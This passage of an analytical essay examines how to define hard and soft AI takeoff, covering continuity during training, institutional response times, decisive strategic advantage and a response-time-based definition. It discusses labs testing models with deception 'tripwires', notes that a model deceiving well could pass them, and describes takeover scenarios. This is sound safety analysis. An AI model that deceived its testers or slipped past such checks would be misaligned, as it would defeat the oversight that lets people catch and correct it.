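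Staged supervision depends on the gap between actual systems, and a smooth graph can hide that gap. In a reply reproduced in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Grace said she usually uses "discontinuity" to mean that one system does much better than the previous one. She saw no reason to care about a sudden improvement during training unless it made the finished system discontinuously better than its predecessor.

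Her usage suits forecasts about finished systems, but supervisors also need to know what happens during training. Developers can save copies of a model as it trains and test each one. *Continuity assumptions* describes a laboratory that constantly tests a large model on "tripwires", tasks meant to reveal deception. If the ability to deceive grows continuously, the model can't go from very bad at deception to mortally dangerous in a single training step. The laboratory could stop the run while the model was still clumsy at deception, then use the model to test alignment ideas and convince sceptics.

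This safeguard also works only for a limited time, because a model that deceives well enough might pass the tests. Suppose a model goes from clumsy to undetectable deception in two hours of training. A laboratory that tests it every ten minutes has about twelve chances to notice, while one that tests it once a week would probably have none.

The same post distinguishes continuity over calendar time from continuity over the course of learning. Its example is the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, whose jump in ability looks much smaller when plotted against the effort spent on learning. A takeoff could therefore look discontinuous to the public, who see only finished systems, but continuous to developers, who can test intermediate versions.

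Developers can also choose to take smaller steps. Before training a model with 10,000 times the compute of the last one, they could train one with 100 times the compute, which would add only 1 per cent to the cost of the large run. The extra run would take time, though, and a company racing its competitors might not be willing to wait.

### How long institutions take

Shah, who works on AGI safety at DeepMind, describes another benefit of a gradual takeoff in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He thinks people could correct AI systems as they went, and that the systems would probably fail in smaller ways before failing in ways that could cause extinction. He expects people to learn from the smaller failures instead of patching them and redeploying the system, though he predicts that several people will disagree.

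His argument depends on both small steps and time. A jump could skip the smaller failures. But if a harmless failure happens on Monday and a catastrophic one is possible by Wednesday, investigators can't do much with the warning, even if progress between the two is smooth.

Governments usually need much longer than investigators. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force forty months later, in August 2024, though many of its duties did not yet apply. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear weapons. A company can pause its own training without anyone else's agreement, but a treaty requires rival governments to agree on terms and on how to check compliance. Bostrom's bands don't reflect these differences. A ten-month takeoff counts as moderate, and it leaves time for a good deal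 of testing but little time to negotiate a treaty.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, discuss review boards that would assess risky AI projects. They compare these boards with the US health department's reviews of biological research that could be misused, which help decide whether a project gets funding and what precautions it must take. An AI review board could stop a project or direct money to a safer one. But Barrett and Baum acknowledge that it might misjudge the risk, might have no power over research in other countries and might never hear of a secret project. More time would help the board judge the risk, but would not necessarily help with the other two problems.

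Governments can also prepare before a takeoff begins. They could spend years drafting a law that halts training when a test score passes a threshold, then enforce it within days. They might be better prepared for a ten-day takeoff they expected than for a one-year takeoff that surprised everyone. For institutions, the amount of warning can matter as much as the length of the takeoff, and a discontinuity can remove the warning.

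The commenter's guess about institutions also has some support. According to *Continuity assumptions*, people who expect a discontinuity usually imagine that politics will still be much like today's when it happens. In a continuous takeoff, weaker AI may already have changed politics and international relations before the most powerful systems arrive. An agency designed for present-day governments might therefore suit a discontinuous takeoff better than a continuous one. This also depends on time, because the earlier stages must last long enough for AI to affect politics.

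### Whether one project gains a decisive lead

Even a takeoff with small steps and plenty of warning could leave one company or government in control of everyone else. Bostrom calls the necessary lead a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. Whether anyone gets such a lead depends on locality, which is how much of the gain goes to one project.

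A reader of *Modelling Continuous Progress*, apparently Barnett since he refers to his own post on different kinds of takeoff, saw locality as the two camps' main disagreement. His view fits the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson well. Martin replied that MIRI expects a single system to pull ahead because MIRI thinks self-improvement is an all-or-nothing ability that depends on a few key insights.

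Kokotajlo argues that a soft takeoff can still lead to a decisive strategic advantage. Martin quotes a scenario of this kind, in which the leading AI companies "go quiet" early on. Some receive huge investments and others become government projects. The companies keep using public research but stop publishing their own. The leading project starts a year ahead, and spying, sales and leaks cut this lead to six months. By then progress is so fast that a six-month lead is like one of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution.

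A lead can grow in capability while it shrinks in time. If all projects double their capability every *D* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as its nearest rival. A one-year lead therefore makes the leader twice as capable if capability doubles every year, while a six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable if capability doubles every month.

It is less clear whether such a lead would be decisive, even at the scale the scenario describes. Britain industrialised decades before many of its neighbours and didn't conquer them, so the equivalent of fifteen years might not be enough. But an army of 1900 would probably have defeated an army of 1750, so a lead equivalent to 150 years might be enough. In the scenario, it is only reasonably likely, and perhaps still not probable, that the leader could take over the world.

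Another commenter on *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gave a reason outsiders might not see the lead coming. A group with a promising new method might use it to improve its AI before trying to make money from it, because its programmers already know how to do AI research and could do this work internally, without designing or marketing a product.

Martin thinks a discontinuity essentially guarantees that one system will take over, while a continuous takeoff needs some further reason for a gap to open between the leader and its rivals. The guarantee seems too strong, because the outcome depends on how far behind the rivals are. If the discontinuity comes at a certain amount of compute, five companies could reach it in the same week, and if it comes from an insight that fits in a short paper, a leak could give that insight to everyone.

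### Measuring takeoff against the response

Barrett and Baum distinguish hard from soft takeoff by whether people can intervene. In a hard takeoff, AI improves rapidly, "with no opportunity for human intervention", while in a soft takeoff it improves slowly enough for people to intervene significantly. They add that, by definition, even people with enhanced abilities couldn't keep up with a hard takeoff.

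Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that would have to combine to cause a catastrophe. It gives the same three routes to both hard and soft takeoff: more hardware, faster hardware and better software. The distinction between hard and soft therefore does not depend on the mechanism or on a discontinuity.

The distinction affects which safety measures can work. Some researchers hope to shape an AI's goals during takeoff through reward and punishment, somewhat as parents raise a child. Barrett and Baum point out that this requires a soft takeoff. Enhancing human abilities would also help mainly in a soft takeoff, since enhanced people might keep up with the AI for much of it. In a hard takeoff, designers have to build in the safeguards before it begins, because they can't adjust the AI afterwards.

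An example shows how this definition differs from the other two. Suppose a safety review takes three months and AI capability doubles every month. If the first review examines a system at level 100, the newest system will be at 800 when it ends, so the second review will examine a system eight times as capable. Capability follows a single exponential, without a jump or a kink, and takes a little over three months to go from 100 to 1,000, which Bostrom would call moderate. But if the reviewers' methods work only on systems up to twice as capable as the last one they understood, their methods will already fail at the second review.

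Adding reviewers can reduce the jump in capability from one reviewed system to the next without reducing the delay. If the government hired two more teams, it could start a review every month, and each review would examine a system only twice as capable as the last. But each review would still take three months, so by the time its results arrived, the newest system would still be eight times as capable as the one reviewed.

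If capability instead jumped eightfold overnight once every three months, the original reviewers would face the same sequence of systems, at 100, 800 and 6,400. The extra teams would be useless, because there would be no systems at 200 or 400 to examine. So discontinuities still matter under this definition, because they limit how people can respond.

The table compares some response times with two speeds of takeoff. The entries show how much capability grows before the response is complete.

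| Response | Time it takes | If capability doubles every year | If capability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | 1 day | 0.2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Safety review | 3 months | 19 per cent | Eightfold |
| A law like the AI Act | 40 months | Tenfold | About a trillionfold |

Growth would almost certainly stop before reaching a trillionfold, but by then the law would be irrelevant to the systems it was written for.

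One reader of *Continuity assumptions* suggested a condition that covers both jumps and steep curves. A function is *Lipschitz continuous* if its rate of change never exceeds some fixed limit. The reader's question was therefore how fast technology can possibly progress. A speed limit on its own is too strict, because it excludes even a tiny, harmless jump. A better test combines it with the time people need to respond. Let *I*(*t*) be capability at time *t* and *R* the response time. A takeoff is soft for a given responder if

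*I*(*t* + *R*) ÷ *I*(*t*) ≤ *m*

throughout the takeoff, where *m* is the largest increase the responder can handle. The reviewers in the example have *R* = 3 months and *m* = 2. They face a ratio of 8, so for them the takeoff is hard.

This test gives sensible answers in the earlier cases. On the 118-year path, capability grows by about 21 per cent in forty months, so even legislators could probably keep up. In the final week of the ten-day takeoff, capability grows more than sevenfold, so the takeoff is hard for a committee that can handle a doubling but needs a week to act. The same takeoff is soft for an automated monitor that can handle a doubling and respond within a day, because capability never quite doubles in a single day.

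### The trouble with depending on the responder

The most obvious weakness of this definition is that it classifies the same takeoff differently for the monitor and the committee. A takeoff could also be soft for a country with a well-staffed safety agency and hard for a neighbour without one. If a government closed its agency, a soft takeoff would become hard without any change in the AI. Two forecasters who agreed on every future capability could still disagree about whether the takeoff would be hard or soft because one trusted regulators more.

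Someone who cares mainly about preparation might accept this, since closing the agency does make the situation more dangerous. But readers of a forecast of a "hard takeoff" would then not know whether the problem was fast technology or slow government. Even a fifty-year takeoff would count as hard if every government needed sixty years to act. Calling it hard might encourage people to look for ways to slow the technology when they could do more by speeding up the response.

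Response times are also hard to predict. Governments may act much faster in an emergency, and AI may help reviewers work faster, so *R* could shrink during the takeoff. A prediction of a hard takeoff could also prompt a rule requiring developers to wait for approval after each doubling. Going from 100 to 1,000 would then require four reviews and take at least a year instead of a little over three months, which would make the takeoff soft.

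Barrett and Baum's wording also does not cover cases between "no opportunity" to intervene and "significant" intervention. It treats intervening as much the same as keeping up, although a person may be able to switch off a computer without understanding what it is doing. The review-interval test is more exact, but unlike elapsed time, it requires a capability scale on which "twice as capable" has a clear meaning.

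A definition based on the ability to respond may also assume what safety researchers are trying to find out. Larsen warns in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that people who say "slow takeoff" easily bring in other claims, such as that the world will have woken up to AI or that alignment will be much easier. This definition would make part of this true by definition, so "people can intervene in a soft takeoff" would no longer be a testable prediction. Larsen prefers to state how much time will separate two named milestones, such as the automation of coding and the automation of all AI research. Someone could then estimate how long a review or a law would take and compare that with the time between the milestones.
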